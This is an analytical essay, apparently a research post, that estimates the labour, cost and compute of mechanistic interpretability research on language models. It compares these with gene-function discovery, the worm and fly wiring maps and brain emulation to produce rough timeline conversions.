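*f*(*i*) = sum over all papers *j* of *n*(*i*, *j*) / *n*(*j*)

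where *n*(*i*, *j*) is the number of times paper *j* mentions gene *i*, and *n*(*j*) is the number of times it mentions any gene. One FPE is then as much literature as a single paper about that gene and nothing else. Sinha and colleagues ran the count over more than two million full papers, the abstracts of many more, and American patents, up to the end of 2017.

| Literature on the gene | Protein-coding genes | Share of all FPEs |
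|---|---|---|
| More than 500 FPEs | 1,610 | 78.5% |
| 100 to 500 | 3,207 | 15.8% |
| 10 to 100 | 6,439 | About 5% |
| 1 to 10 | 4,571 | 0.4% |
| Less than 1 | 1,997 | 0.02% |
| Never mentioned | 2,200 to 5,200 | None |

Sinha and colleagues call a gene well studied if it has at least 100 full publication equivalents (FPEs). By that standard, 4,817 genes were well studied, under a quarter of the 20,000 to 23,000 that humans are thought to have. Roughly 10,000 had fewer than ten FPEs.

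The shortage comes from how researchers distributed their effort. The literature on proteins came to about 4.6 million FPEs, so an even split would have given each of 20,000 genes around 230, more than twice the threshold. But researchers wrote most of those papers about genes they already knew well. This selection effect matters when choosing past cases to forecast from.

FPEs are a crude measure, as two proteins from the same complex show. The complex attaches other proteins to a fatty anchor. Finding one of the two, PIG-K, along with its location in the cell and its function, took five papers and less than three years. Researchers discovered the other, GAA1, in 1995, but its function became clear only in 2014, after about 15 more papers. Both took far fewer than 100 FPEs, so the threshold is better for comparing periods than for judging whether a particular gene is understood.

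### Discovery after the genome

With the sequence public, biologists no longer had to hunt for a gene before studying it, yet Sinha and colleagues found that they worked through the unknown genes more slowly. The number of proteins appearing in the literature for the first time fell from 526 in 2000 to 186 in 2017. This yearly count had been growing by nine or ten a year during the 1980s and 1990s, and after 2000 it shrank by about 18 a year.

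First mentions had to fall eventually because unmentioned genes were running out, with 17,824 already mentioned by 2017. The number of genes reaching ten FPEs each year is a better measure, since thousands were still below that level. That number was about 300 around 2000 and had fallen by 76, or about a quarter, by 2017. The number of life-science papers published each year doubled over the same period, so there were about 2.7 times as many papers for each gene that reached ten FPEs.

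Biologists had also shifted toward genes whose product is a working RNA molecule instead of a protein. Only 22 of these were first mentioned in 2000, compared with 386 in 2017. The growth in these RNA genes offsets the whole decline in first mentions of protein-coding genes, and over half of the decline at ten FPEs. For both kinds of gene together, Sinha and colleagues find a roughly flat rate of discovery at the lower thresholds and modest growth at most of the higher ones.

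The cost of sequencing a human genome fell more than 60,000-fold between September 2001 and late 2015, when NHGRI's figure dropped below $1,500. If that cost had been holding biologists back, discoveries about gene function should have surged. Sinha and colleagues also note that 98.7% of the 4,817 well-studied genes had passed ten FPEs before 2001, so work on nearly all of them began before the human genome was published.

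Sequencing was still useful for understanding. By June 2000 researchers had already used the draft to pinpoint dozens of disease genes, and such a discovery can matter a great deal to patients even if it adds few FPEs. But it mostly identifies which gene is involved, and explaining how that gene causes the disease is a separate job.

Sinha and colleagues see no scientific or financial reason for the decline and suspect that funding rules steer researchers away from hard, unfamiliar genes. Habit clearly plays some part, since a later study in *PLOS Biology*, described in Medical Forum's *Investigating the “unknome”*, found that researchers were more likely to investigate human genes from groups that were already well known. Alternatively, the remaining genes may be harder to study, for instance because they matter only in rare cell types or under unusual conditions. We can't tell from literature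 counts which explanation is right. The distinction matters because better incentives could quickly fix a reluctance to study unfamiliar genes.

### A cell with 473 genes

Human genes may be slow to explain because there are so many of them, and one way to check is to study a much smaller genome. In *Design and Synthesis of a Minimal Bacterial Genome* (2016), Clyde Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute described JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium whose genome they had built chemically, leaving out nearly every gene it could do without. It had 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow on its own in the laboratory.

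The researchers knew every letter of this genome because they had synthesized it. They also knew that almost every gene was needed for survival or healthy growth, because they had disrupted genes and watched which cells died or grew slowly. Yet they could not say what 149 of the 473 genes, nearly a third, did. They knew the general function of 84 of these, such as moving some substance across the membrane, but not the specifics, such as which substance. They did not know even the general function of the other 65.

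Their first designs had relied mostly on what molecular biologists already knew about essential genes, and failed to produce a living cell. They succeeded only after more rounds of disrupting genes showed which extra ones to keep. Such an experiment can show that a part matters without showing what it does.

Some of the gap has closed since. In *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome* (2019), Magdalena Antczak and colleagues combined several computer methods that infer a protein's function from its resemblance to known ones. They assigned functions to 66 of the 149 proteins, many of them probable transporters, which leaves 83. The assignments are predictions and count for less than laboratory tests, but 44% in three years is decent progress for work done mostly on computers. The same methods will probably do less for the remaining proteins, which tended to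 have no well-studied relatives to compare them with.

### Testing thousands of genes at once

Until recently a biologist who wanted to know what a gene does would usually disrupt that gene in its own batch of cells and look for changes. Perturb-seq does this for thousands of genes in one batch. It works as follows:

1. Researchers make a mixed library of short RNA "guides". Each guide steers a protein to one gene, where it turns the gene's activity down.
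2. They use viruses to deliver the guides to a large population of cells, at a dose low enough that most of the cells that receive a guide get only one.
3. After some days they isolate the cells in tiny droplets and tag the RNA in each cell with its own barcode.
4. They sequence everything together. The barcode tells them which RNA came from which cell, and the guide tells them which gene was turned down in it.
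5. They average over the cells with the same target and compare them with untouched cells.

A single intervention therefore gives readings on thousands of other genes. Because sequencing produces these readings, its low cost finally helps researchers study what genes do.

Joseph Replogle and colleagues applied the method across the genome in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (2022). They turned down nearly 10,000 genes, roughly all those active in the human leukaemia cells they used, and measured more than 2.5 million cells. That is at most about 250 cells per gene, since the total includes smaller experiments on essential genes.

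Assuming that preparation and sequencing together cost 20 to 50 cents per cell, a figure that does not come from the paper, the total is roughly $50 to $125 per gene, or $0.5 million to $1.25 million for 10,000 genes, excluding salaries. In 2025 the drug company Xaira Therapeutics released a larger dataset, X-Atlas/Orion, with eight million cells covering all human protein-coding genes in two cell lines. That is about 200 cells per gene in each line, so the extra cells were used to cover more genes and a second cell type, not to measure each gene in more cells.

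At these prices, turning down every human gene once in one cell type costs less than the yearly budget of many laboratories. But the body has hundreds of cell types, and a gene with no visible effect in a leukaemia cell may be vital in a neuron. Combinations are a bigger problem because 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs. At $50 a pair, testing them all in one cell type would cost $10 billion.

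The readout also doesn't explain what a gene does. It shows only which genes became more or less active, so researchers guess at a gene's function by looking for known genes whose loss has a similar effect. Replogle and colleagues used this method to propose roles for several poorly understood genes, including C7orf26, which is named only for its position on chromosome 7. Turning it down had much the same effect as turning down parts of Integrator, a large protein complex that helps to process RNA. They then used ordinary biochemistry to confirm that C7orf26 was part of the complex, pulling the proteins out of cells and checking which ones came out together.

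## How many people and experiments has interpretability used?

Nobody has kept accounts for interpretability as NHGRI did for sequencing. Estimates of its researcher-years therefore rely on scattered head counts and some assumptions, and are accurate only to within about a factor of three. The cost of an experiment is easier to estimate because it is mostly arithmetic.

### Counting the people

Neel Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that interpretability had fairly recently grown to "a couple of hundred people". Five years earlier, a handful of people had worked on it.

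Public staff pages suggest a number of the same order of magnitude. In 2025, ten groups that work mainly on interpretability had a total of roughly 120 full-time people, including about 40 at Anthropic, 29 at Goodfire and 15 at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory. The count excludes Nanda's team at Google DeepMind and most university researchers, so 120 is a reasonable low estimate.

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that over 600 people attended the field's workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Many were probably students choosing a topic or visitors from neighbouring fields, but some full-time researchers must have missed it. So 600 seems a fair upper limit on the number of people working full-time in the field.

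To calculate cumulative researcher-years, we also need head counts for the years in between. If "a handful" means five people in 2020, the field must have roughly doubled every year to reach 200 in 2025. For the table, we assume a constant annual growth rate from 2020 to 2025 and a constant number of people from 2015 to 2020. For 2026, we guess no growth in the low case and 50% growth in the other two.

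| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time people in 2020 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Full-time people in 2025 | 120 | 200 | 600 |
| Researcher-years, 2015 to 2025 | 275 | 400 | 1,450 |
| Full-time people in 2026 | 120 | 300 | 900 |
| Researcher-years, 2015 to 2026 | About 400 | About 700 | About 2,350 |

The middle total is at least nine times what the worm's wiring map took and about 6% of the upper estimate for the Human Genome Project. In all three cases, more than 60% of the interpretability work falls in 2025 and 2026. The field is over a decade old, but hardly anyone was working on it for most of that time.

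The number of published papers gives a weak check on the total. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, accepted about 657 safety-related interpretability papers between 2019 and mid-2026, according to an AI classifier run on every title and abstract. That is around one paper per researcher-year in the middle case, which is plausible. But the count misses a lot of work published elsewhere, such as Anthropic's two main papers on tracing circuits, which it published on its own website.

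The money is harder to pin down. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that compiles figures from elsewhere, puts worldwide investment in interpretability research at $50–100 million a year. For 200 people that is $250,000 to $500,000 each, about right for company salaries plus computing. For 600 people it would be $83,000 to $167,000 each, which sounds more like a field of graduate students. (Goodfire alone raised $50 million in April 2025, but a company spends such a sum over several years.)

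At the middle rate, 700 researcher-years cost between $175 million and $350 million. So the "millions of dollars" that Hendrycks and Hiscott complained about in AI Frontiers probably come to a few hundred million, roughly what the draft human genome cost.

### What one patch costs

Nanda's example of activation patching in the Wiblin interview is a model that knows Michael Jordan played basketball, where the researchers want to find out which parts hold that fact. In outline:

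1. They run the model on a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays, and save its internal values.
2. They run it on the same question about Babe Ruth, a baseball player, and record how strongly it favours "basketball" over "baseball".
3. They run the Babe Ruth question again, but overwrite one component's value with the value saved from the Jordan run. The component might be a single neuron, or an attention head, which moves information from one word to another. The model recomputes everything that comes after it.
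4. They record the score again. The change in the score is that component's effect.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component they want to test.

A component that pushes the answer towards basketball carries some of the information about Jordan.

Each patch costs one run of the model. A run takes about 2 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, where a token is a word or part of a word. (The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token.) For a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens:

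2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹² operations

A graphics processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second takes 3.5 milliseconds per run, so it can do about a million runs an hour. If it rents for $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 500,000 runs.

Real patching is slower than the formula suggests. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed patches of single neurons in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They made 2,416 patches in 16.4 seconds on one task and 5,664 in 21.8 seconds on another, or about 150 and 260 a second. At $2 an hour, that is 270,000 to 470,000 patches per dollar, which is close to the formula's answer only because their prompts were short. If a prompt had about 20 tokens, the formula would predict about 1,100 patches a second, four to seven times more than they got. Their processor may have been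 slower than the one the formula assumes.

Even so, patching each of Gemma's roughly 600,000 neurons once, on one short prompt, would take about an hour and cost around $2.

Nobody has counted how many patches the field has made. If 200 researchers each kept one processor busy all year at 150 patches a second, they would make about 950 billion patches at a cost of $3.5 million. The real number is surely far lower, because researchers also use their processors for other things and spend much of the year thinking about results.

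At the frontier the price is less trivial. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so take an imaginary one that uses a trillion parameters for every token. Researchers would also rather patch features than neurons, because features are easier to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found around a hundred active features per token in the models they studied. If this held for larger models, the costs at $2 an hour would be:

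| | 7 billion parameters, 100 tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 100 tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time per run | 3.5 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Runs per dollar | 500,000 | 3,600 | 36 |
| Patching every active feature once | 2 cents | $3 | $28,000 |
| Patching every pair of active features | $100 | $14,000 | $14 billion |

Engineers could reduce these costs, for instance by not recomputing the part of a run before the patch, but that would save perhaps half, so a $14 billion experiment would still cost billions. Interventions cost almost nothing in small models on short prompts, but testing pairs of features in a large model working through a long document would cost more than testing every pair of human genes in one cell type (about $10 billion).

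### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Researchers who want to cover many components and many prompts usually start with a shortcut called attribution patching. They run the model once forwards and once backwards. The backward pass, which developers also use in training, gives the gradient, which is how fast the score would change with a tiny change in each internal value. Multiplying the gradient for each value by the change a real patch would make gives an estimate of the patch's effect for every component at once.

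Let *M* be the score, *a* a component's current value and *δ* the change that the patch makes. Then:

- exact effect = *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*)
- estimated effect = (slope of *M* at *a*) × *δ*

With a slope of 2 and a change of 0.5, the estimate is 1. If the curve flattens and the score rises by only 0.6, the estimate is 0.4 too high.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Aaquib Syed and colleagues, 2023) compared estimated with exact effects for the connections inside a model. The estimates matched the exact effects surprisingly poorly (an R² of 0.27, where 1 would be perfect) and were about twice as large.

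Overestimates are fairly harmless if researchers check the top candidates with exact patches afterwards. Missed components are a bigger problem because nobody goes back to check them. János Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the shortcut can miss a component in *AtP* (2024). An attention head may already focus so strongly on one word that a slight nudge changes nothing, although a full swap would. Or a component may have positive and negative effects that cancel, so its slope is near zero. They fix the first problem by recomputing the attention step properly, and the second by randomly dropping parts of the backward pass, which breaks up the cancellation.

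The errors are still large in many cases. Zhang and Wang (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and task in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For the five most important components, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of the true effects. Errors were largest on factual recall, where they exceeded 40% in all five models. In GPT-2, a small early language model, one attention head ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by the shortcut, low enough to be left off a shortlist.

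Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, not to the patched component itself. They correct for it by also measuring how the slope changes along the way, which adds a term:

corrected effect = slope × *δ* + ½ × (rate at which the slope changes) × *δ*²

For a component with many values, the last part becomes a matrix calculation. The correction takes about three times as long as a single backward pass. It works well on some tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the error on the task of working out which of two named people receives something fell from 20% to 8%, and to 3.5% when Zhang and Wang split the correction into five steps. On factual recall in the same model, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%. In one small model, the single-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%.

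Zhang and colleagues instead combine the shortcut with some exact patches. They patch 256 neurons exactly in each layer, find the typical error of the shortcut's estimates in a representative sample of those neurons, and adjust the estimates for all the unpatched neurons by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than spending the same time on extra exact patches alone. On one task, it got the total error under 1% nearly eight times faster than checking neurons one by one. On another, 32 ordinary patches were enough, so the combined method wasn't worth the extra time.

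Exact patches on a model of this size take so little compute that the shortcut mainly helps researchers who have thousands of prompts or a much larger model. They still need exact patches to check whether the shortcut has worked.

### Human hours per explanation

Researchers' time costs far more than patches. If a researcher costs $250,000 to $500,000 a year, an hour of their work costs $125 to $250, enough to buy at least 60 million runs of the 7-billion-parameter model.

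In 2023, DeepMind spent months partly explaining how Chinchilla does one task. If two to five people spent three to six months on it, the work took 0.5 to 2.5 researcher-years, or 1,000 to 5,000 hours.

Two years later, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) put the human effort at a few hours per circuit, for prompts of only tens of words. Software now did much of the searching. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the original's layers of neurons using features that people can often interpret. For each prompt, a program then draws a graph of which features influenced which others. It cuts the number of features about tenfold but loses around 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links still remain. A researcher groups similar features by hand, follows the main paths to the answer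 and proposes an explanation.

The replacement model may work differently from the original, so researchers have to test the explanation on the original. In the Dallas example, they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" ones, and the original model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. They report that the overall picture usually becomes clear within one or two hours, not counting the tests, but that they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, each success takes four to eight hours, including the failed attempts. Even the successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and the method doesn't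 explain why attention heads attend where they do.

Four to eight hours is at least a hundred times less than the Chinchilla analysis took, but I don't think the comparison is fair. A traced graph explains one answer to one prompt, while the DeepMind team was trying to explain a whole task. The four to eight hours also exclude the time spent building the tools. The paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku has 27 authors and covers about ten behaviours. If each author worked on it for half a year, that is about 2,700 hours per behaviour, in the middle of the range for Chinchilla. As with the fly's brain, most of the time is saved on later work, once the tools exist.

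Preparing the replacement model for tracing also takes a lot of computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a common Nvidia processor, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. At $2 an hour, that is about $420 and $7,700.

They don't give a figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but we can make a rough estimate. The cost rises with the number of features multiplied by the amount of training text, and with the size of the original model. The estimate for the 9-billion-parameter model assumes 5 million features and 3 billion tokens. For Haiku they used 30 million features and about 16 billion tokens, which takes 32 times as much computation even if Haiku is no larger. That comes to about 123,000 processor-hours, or $250,000.

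A complete set of features might be out of reach with this method. Amodei guesses there are a billion features, 33 times as many as Haiku's replacement model had. Compute per training step grows with the number of features, and Ameisen and colleagues also lengthen training almost in proportion to that number. The cost would therefore rise by nearly 33 × 33, or about a thousandfold, to around $250 million. That is more than twice the high estimate of what the whole field spends in a year. At that price the field would need better methods, which Ameisen and colleagues expect to replace this one.

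### Labelling the features

To label a newly found feature, someone reads passages of text that activate it and works out what they have in common. At five minutes per feature, labeling 30 million features would take 2.5 million hours, or 1,250 researcher-years, which is more than the middle estimate of the field's total effort so far.

Anthropic has an AI model label the features, a method Amodei calls autointerpretability. If the model reads 3,000 tokens per feature at $1 per million tokens (both assumed), labeling 30 million features would cost $90,000.

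These labels may be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked some of their own labels on addition, where they could test a feature on every possible sum. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. From the example texts, they had thought it detected sums ending in 5, because 5 usually came next. They made numerous mistakes like this even though addition is about the easiest subject to label, and they expect worse for vaguer concepts, such as the many shades of refusing a request. An AI that labels 30 million features from the same kind of examples could easily make the same mistakes.

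Researchers were still finding circuits manually in 2025. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of them and wrote that Anthropic was trying to automate the search. At four to eight hours each, a million circuits would take 2,000 to 4,000 researcher-years. AI agents have probably reduced the time per circuit since then.

### Who can run the experiments

Patching a model requires access to its parameters. Someone who uses a closed model through a website or a programming interface can read its answers but can't change its internal values. So only the developer's staff, and any outsiders the developer gives access, can run these experiments on the strongest closed models.

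Everyone else works on open-weights models, whose files anyone can download. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) released its tracing method as free software for several popular open-weights models, and the website Neuronpedia lets people make and explore graphs without installing anything. Amodei has urged academics to work on interpretability, arguing that many parts of it don't need huge computing resources.

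Zhang and Wang work at two American universities, and Wang had no outside funding for their study. Their largest model has 9 billion parameters. They dismiss one rival correction method as infeasible for models with 8 billion parameters or more because it needs about 25 processor-days per task. At $2 per processor-hour, that is $1,200 per task, a very small expense for an AI company.

An open model with a trillion parameters would be even harder for them to study. At one byte per parameter, just loading it takes thirteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

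## How are biological decades converted, and what do the conversions give?

Nobody appears to have published a conversion of biology's decades into estimates for interpretability. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah lists reasons why networks are much easier to study than brains, but doesn't turn them into a rate. *Prospects for alignment automation* measures research tasks in person-months, but only to describe how capable an AI researcher would have to be. The calculations here therefore only illustrate what follows from a given assumption, and no single result is a sound basis for planning.

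### Three ways to divide

A conversion takes something biologists used up and divides it by the rate at which interpretability researchers use it today:

- years by labour = researcher-years spent ÷ people in the field now
- years by experiments = experiments run ÷ experiments the field can run per year now
- years by money = money spent ÷ the field's yearly budget now

All three formulas apply the old total to the new task, which assumes that the two tasks are equally large and that each unit is as useful as it was in biology. For labour, this means that a researcher gets as much done in a year in 2026 as in 1975, and that 300 people finish in 1/300 of the time one person would take. For experiments, it means that researchers learn as much from a patch as from stimulating a neuron. For money, it means that a dollar, after inflation, buys the same amount of progress in both fields.

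The assumption about experiments is doubtful even within neuroscience. Haspel and colleagues simulated a network of 100 neurons and tried to recover its rules from recordings. Longer recordings improved their predictions somewhat, but artificially disturbing the neurons during the recording improved them much more. The usefulness of an hour of recording therefore depends on how the experiment is done.

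Researcher-years have one clear advantage over calendar years because they depend less on where the count starts. OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the worm, says the worm's wiring map took 13 years. Emmons counts 15, and counting from 1963, when Brenner sent for his first worms, would give 21. The extra years add little labour because few people were working on the map.

### The worm's wiring map

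The worm's map took very roughly 20 to 75 researcher-years, and the middle estimate for interpretability in 2026 is 300 full-time people. By labour, that gives:

- 20 ÷ 300 = 0.07 years, or 24 days
- 75 ÷ 300 = 0.25 years, or three months

With the low and high head counts of 120 and 900, the range widens to between eight days and seven and a half months.

Converting by money gives a similar answer. The map cost about $5 million in 2025 dollars, and interpretability spends perhaps $50–100 million a year, so the field would spend the same sum in 18 to 37 days. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both fields spend much of their money on salaries. If the map took 20 researcher-years, it cost $250,000 per researcher-year, which is about what an interpretability researcher costs today, so dividing by the budget largely repeats the division by head count.

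Conversion can lengthen the timescale of a very large biology project, because interpretability is a small field. The Human Genome Project took 12.5 years and may have used as many as 12,500 researcher-years, which would occupy 300 people for about 42 years.

The worm result also conflicts with what has happened so far. On the middle estimate, interpretability had used 20 researcher-years by about the end of 2018 and 75 by sometime in 2023, yet nobody can fully explain a language model even now. So either the two tasks aren't equally large, or a researcher-year of interpretability achieves far less than a researcher-year of tracing worm neurons.

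The endpoint is wrong too, since AI researchers already have a network's wiring.

### Ninety thousand pairs of neurons

A map of how strongly each neuron affects every other is closer to what interpretability researchers want. The worm has about 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons, and the rig that Haspel and colleagues propose would handle about 50,000 worms a year. Testing one pair per worm would take 90,000 ÷ 50,000 = 1.8 years. A patched run of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5 milliseconds, so 90,000 runs on one processor take 315 seconds, or just over five minutes, which is about 180,000 times faster.

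Assuming one pair per animal is far too pessimistic for worms, though. For their worm neuron atlas, Randi and colleagues activated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others, for up to 40 minutes in each of 113 worms. They covered 23,433 pairs in at most 75 hours of recording, with about 9,000 stimulations. At the same pace, 90,000 pairs would take 12 days of recording, not counting the time to prepare the worms.

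Assuming one pair per run also overestimates the time needed for networks. Researchers can record how a patch changes everything the model computes afterward in a single run, so patching each of 302 components once would cover every pair in about a second.

| Way of counting | Worm | 7-billion-parameter model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per trial in both | 1.8 years | 5 minutes | 180,000 |
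| Many pairs per trial in the worm, one per run in the model | 12 days | 5 minutes | 3,300 |
| Many pairs per trial in both | 12 days | 1 second | 1,000,000 |

Much of the worm's 12 days is spent repeating stimulations. If stimulating each neuron once gave a clear response in every other neuron, 302 stimulations would be enough, and at one every 30 seconds they would take two and a half hours. But Randi and colleagues found that the same stimulation didn't always produce a response, and that the response could change direction. They measured some pairs of neurons up to 59 times, and only 6% of all pairs passed their strict test for a connection.

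A patch gives the same result every time on a given prompt, but its effect varies from prompt to prompt. Repeating all 90,000 runs on 1,000 prompts would still take under four days and cost about $175.

The worm atlas can also be converted in two ways. It has four authors. If each worked on it full time for five years (a guess), it took 20 researcher-years, which again comes to 24 days for 300 people. Its 9,000 stimulations, run as patches, would take about 32 seconds. The two results differ by a factor of 65,000.

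A project can go no faster than its slowest input, which here is people, so the true answer need not lie between the two estimates. The 32 seconds means only that interventions would no longer delay a project like the atlas. The atlas also required people to breed the worms, build the instrument and decide what the responses meant, and the labour figure includes all of that work.

### Correcting for size

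A large language model has far more parts than a worm and does far more things. The simplest correction is to multiply the labour estimate for the worm by the ratio of parts. Google's Gemma-2-9B has roughly 600,000 neurons, about 2,000 times as many as the worm, so 24 days to three months becomes 130 to 500 years. Counting the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet instead gives a ratio of about 100,000 and an estimate of 6,600 to 25,000 years.

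Counting behaviours gives a different answer. Haspel and colleagues list ten basic things a simulated worm should do: crawl forwards, crawl backwards, change speed, steer, turn, stop, feed, defecate, lay eggs and, in males, mate. If a safety team needs to explain only ten behaviours of a model, such as how it recognises a test, the two tasks are the same size by this measure, and the estimate of 24 days to three months needs no correction. If the team wants to explain a million circuits, the ratio is 100,000 again. Even the ten-behaviour comparison overstates what the worm research achieved, because the wiring map explained only some of the ten.

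Multiplying by the number of parts probably overstates the work, because many parts are copies or variations of others. Olah compares the first visual area of the human brain, which has about 150 million neurons, to the early layers of the image network Inception v1, which have about 1,000 distinct neurons. The network reuses the same connection strengths at every position in the image, so researchers can study each kind of neuron once.

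Explanations may also carry over from one network to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a circuit's method can stay much the same across training and model size, even when different components carry it out. The paper also cites a finding that individual features may not reappear when researchers train the feature-finding software a second time, although the broader patterns they belong to do. This makes features a poor unit for counting.

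Haspel and colleagues are relying on a similar saving in brains. A neuron in the human cortex has on the order of 10,000 inputs, and by their calculations it seems infeasible to work out its behaviour by stimulating them. They hope experiments on the worm will show how to predict a neuron's effects from a map labelled with the molecules at each connection. If that works, researchers won't have to repeat the worm experiments for every neuron in a larger brain.

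However, The Transmitter's *Trading places* reports a mathematical result that, in the worst case, fully understanding a network's circuits takes a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The same is true of approximate understanding. The worm's 302 neurons can be silenced in about 8 × 10⁹⁰ different combinations, too many for any laboratory to test. But Chalfie and Sulston worked out the worm's touch circuit by killing a few kinds of cell. The mathematical result rules out an efficient method guaranteed to work on every network, but it doesn't establish how hard typical circuits are to understand.

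### Removing the years spent on instruments

Biologists spent a lot of their time building tools that networks don't need. Haspel and colleagues list ten requirements for reverse engineering the worm, two of which concern how to organise the project. Of the other eight, AI researchers get six more or less free with the model file:

- automatic handling of the animals
- microscopes
- a way to tell the neurons apart
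- equipment to stimulate and record them
- a labelled wiring map
- a fitted model that reproduces the activity

AI researchers still have to choose which behaviours to explain and to check the quality of their results. If all eight tasks took equal effort, which is a crude guess, they could skip three-quarters of the work.

Identifying neurons, for example, takes less work in an artificial network than in a worm. The car-detecting neuron in Inception v1 has the address 4c:447 in every copy of the model, so anyone can look it up and build on what others found. Worm biologists had to develop a colour code to match neurons between animals. Randi and colleagues also needed a strain of worm with a light-sensitive protein and a glowing activity marker in every neuron. They used a drug to control when the genes switched on, so that these additions wouldn't harm the worms as they grew, but the worms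 were still less active than normal ones.

The work of tracing a neuron can be estimated from the mapping projects' records. Human work per neuron fell from very roughly 130 to 500 hours in the worm to between 28 minutes and 4 hours in the fly, once tracing software existed. If understanding one part of a network takes as long as correcting the outline of one fly neuron, Gemma's 600,000 neurons at 28 minutes each would take 140 researcher-years, or about six months for 300 people. Thirty million features at 4 hours each would take 60,000 researcher-years, or 200 years for the same 300 people.

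This lowers the size-corrected range from 130–25,000 years to 0.5–200 years. The new range may be too low, because explaining what a part does is probably harder than correcting its outline. Interpretability researchers also have to invent their own instruments, such as the replacement models they use to trace circuits. A conversion that subtracts the time spent developing biology's instruments without adding time for these will give too short an estimate.

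### Crediting ideas that neuroscientists already had

Interpretability researchers might also save time by starting with concepts that neuroscientists took decades to work out. Hu and colleagues trace these concepts from the early 1970s, when neuroscientists hoped to explain recognition through single neurons, such as cells that respond to faces. By 1986 some were reading an arm's direction of movement from many neurons at once, an approach called population coding. By about 2012 others were studying how this joint activity changes over time. Neuroscientists also learned to ask separately whether information is present in a brain region, whether the brain uses it, and what the region does with it.

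Interpretability researchers could have started from there, but Hu and colleagues find that work on image networks followed a very similar path. By 2014 researchers were finding single neurons that seemed to detect objects. In 2018 others showed that a neuron's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

Going by the dates of these examples, neuroscientists took about 14 years to move beyond single neurons (1972 to 1986), and interpretability researchers took about four, which is 3.5 times faster. A handful of papers is weak evidence for a rate, and experiments that are easy to run could explain the speed just as well as inherited ideas. The Transmitter adds that machine-learning researchers often reinvent neuroscience's tools instead of borrowing them, which suggests they inherit less than they could.

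Hu and colleagues propose five principles for making better use of the inheritance. Researchers should treat their choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis. They should check that the network uses the information they have found, establish what a component does as well as whether it matters, and work out how the components depend on each other. They should also test which parts of an explanation hold under other conditions or in other networks.

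Some of these lessons save time by preventing mistakes. When researchers briefly silence a song region in a zebra finch's brain, its singing suffers at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers. The silencing also disrupted circuits downstream, so its effect exaggerated the region's own role. In artificial networks, switching off an attention head can instead make it look less important than it is, because later components partly compensate.

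Other lessons increase the number of experiments needed. In mice, neurons on both sides of the brain hold a plan for an upcoming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Together these results showed that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side could not have shown this, so a conversion that counts one intervention per part will sometimes underestimate the number needed.

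This correction should be applied to totals that include the years spent working out what to look for. Brain emulation, for example, has used at most about 20,000 researcher-years since 1986, including time spent on instruments and ideas. That much work would take the interpretability field 67 years at its present size. The correction should not be applied to the worm's wiring map, because its 20 to 75 researcher-years were spent mostly on tracing and include hardly any conceptual work to subtract.

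### The corrections side by side

The table keeps the field at 300 people throughout.

| Starting figure | Low and high assumptions | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm map | No correction: 20 or 75 researcher-years | 24 days | 3 months |
| Worm map | Ten behaviours, or a million | 24 days | 25,000 years |
| Worm map | 600,000 neurons, or 30 million features | 130 years | 25,000 years |
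| Fly tracing | The same parts, at 28 minutes or 4 hours each | 6 months | 200 years |
| Brain emulation | Three-quarters of the work was instruments, or none | 17 years | 67 years |
| Brain emulation | Inherited ideas make work 3.5 times faster, or no faster | 19 years | 67 years |
| Brain emulation | Both savings, or neither | 5 years | 67 years |

The size of the task affects the estimate far more than anything else in the table. Going from ten behaviours to a million multiplies the estimate by 100,000, while the savings from instruments and ideas together divide it by 14. Those two savings may overlap, because better instruments could partly explain why interpretability researchers moved beyond single neurons so quickly.

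The estimates in the brain emulation rows could be too high or too low. The 20,000 researcher-years are an upper estimate, and an average of 100 people a year instead of 500 would make all the results one-fifth as long. But nobody has finished emulating a brain, so the total covers only part of the work.

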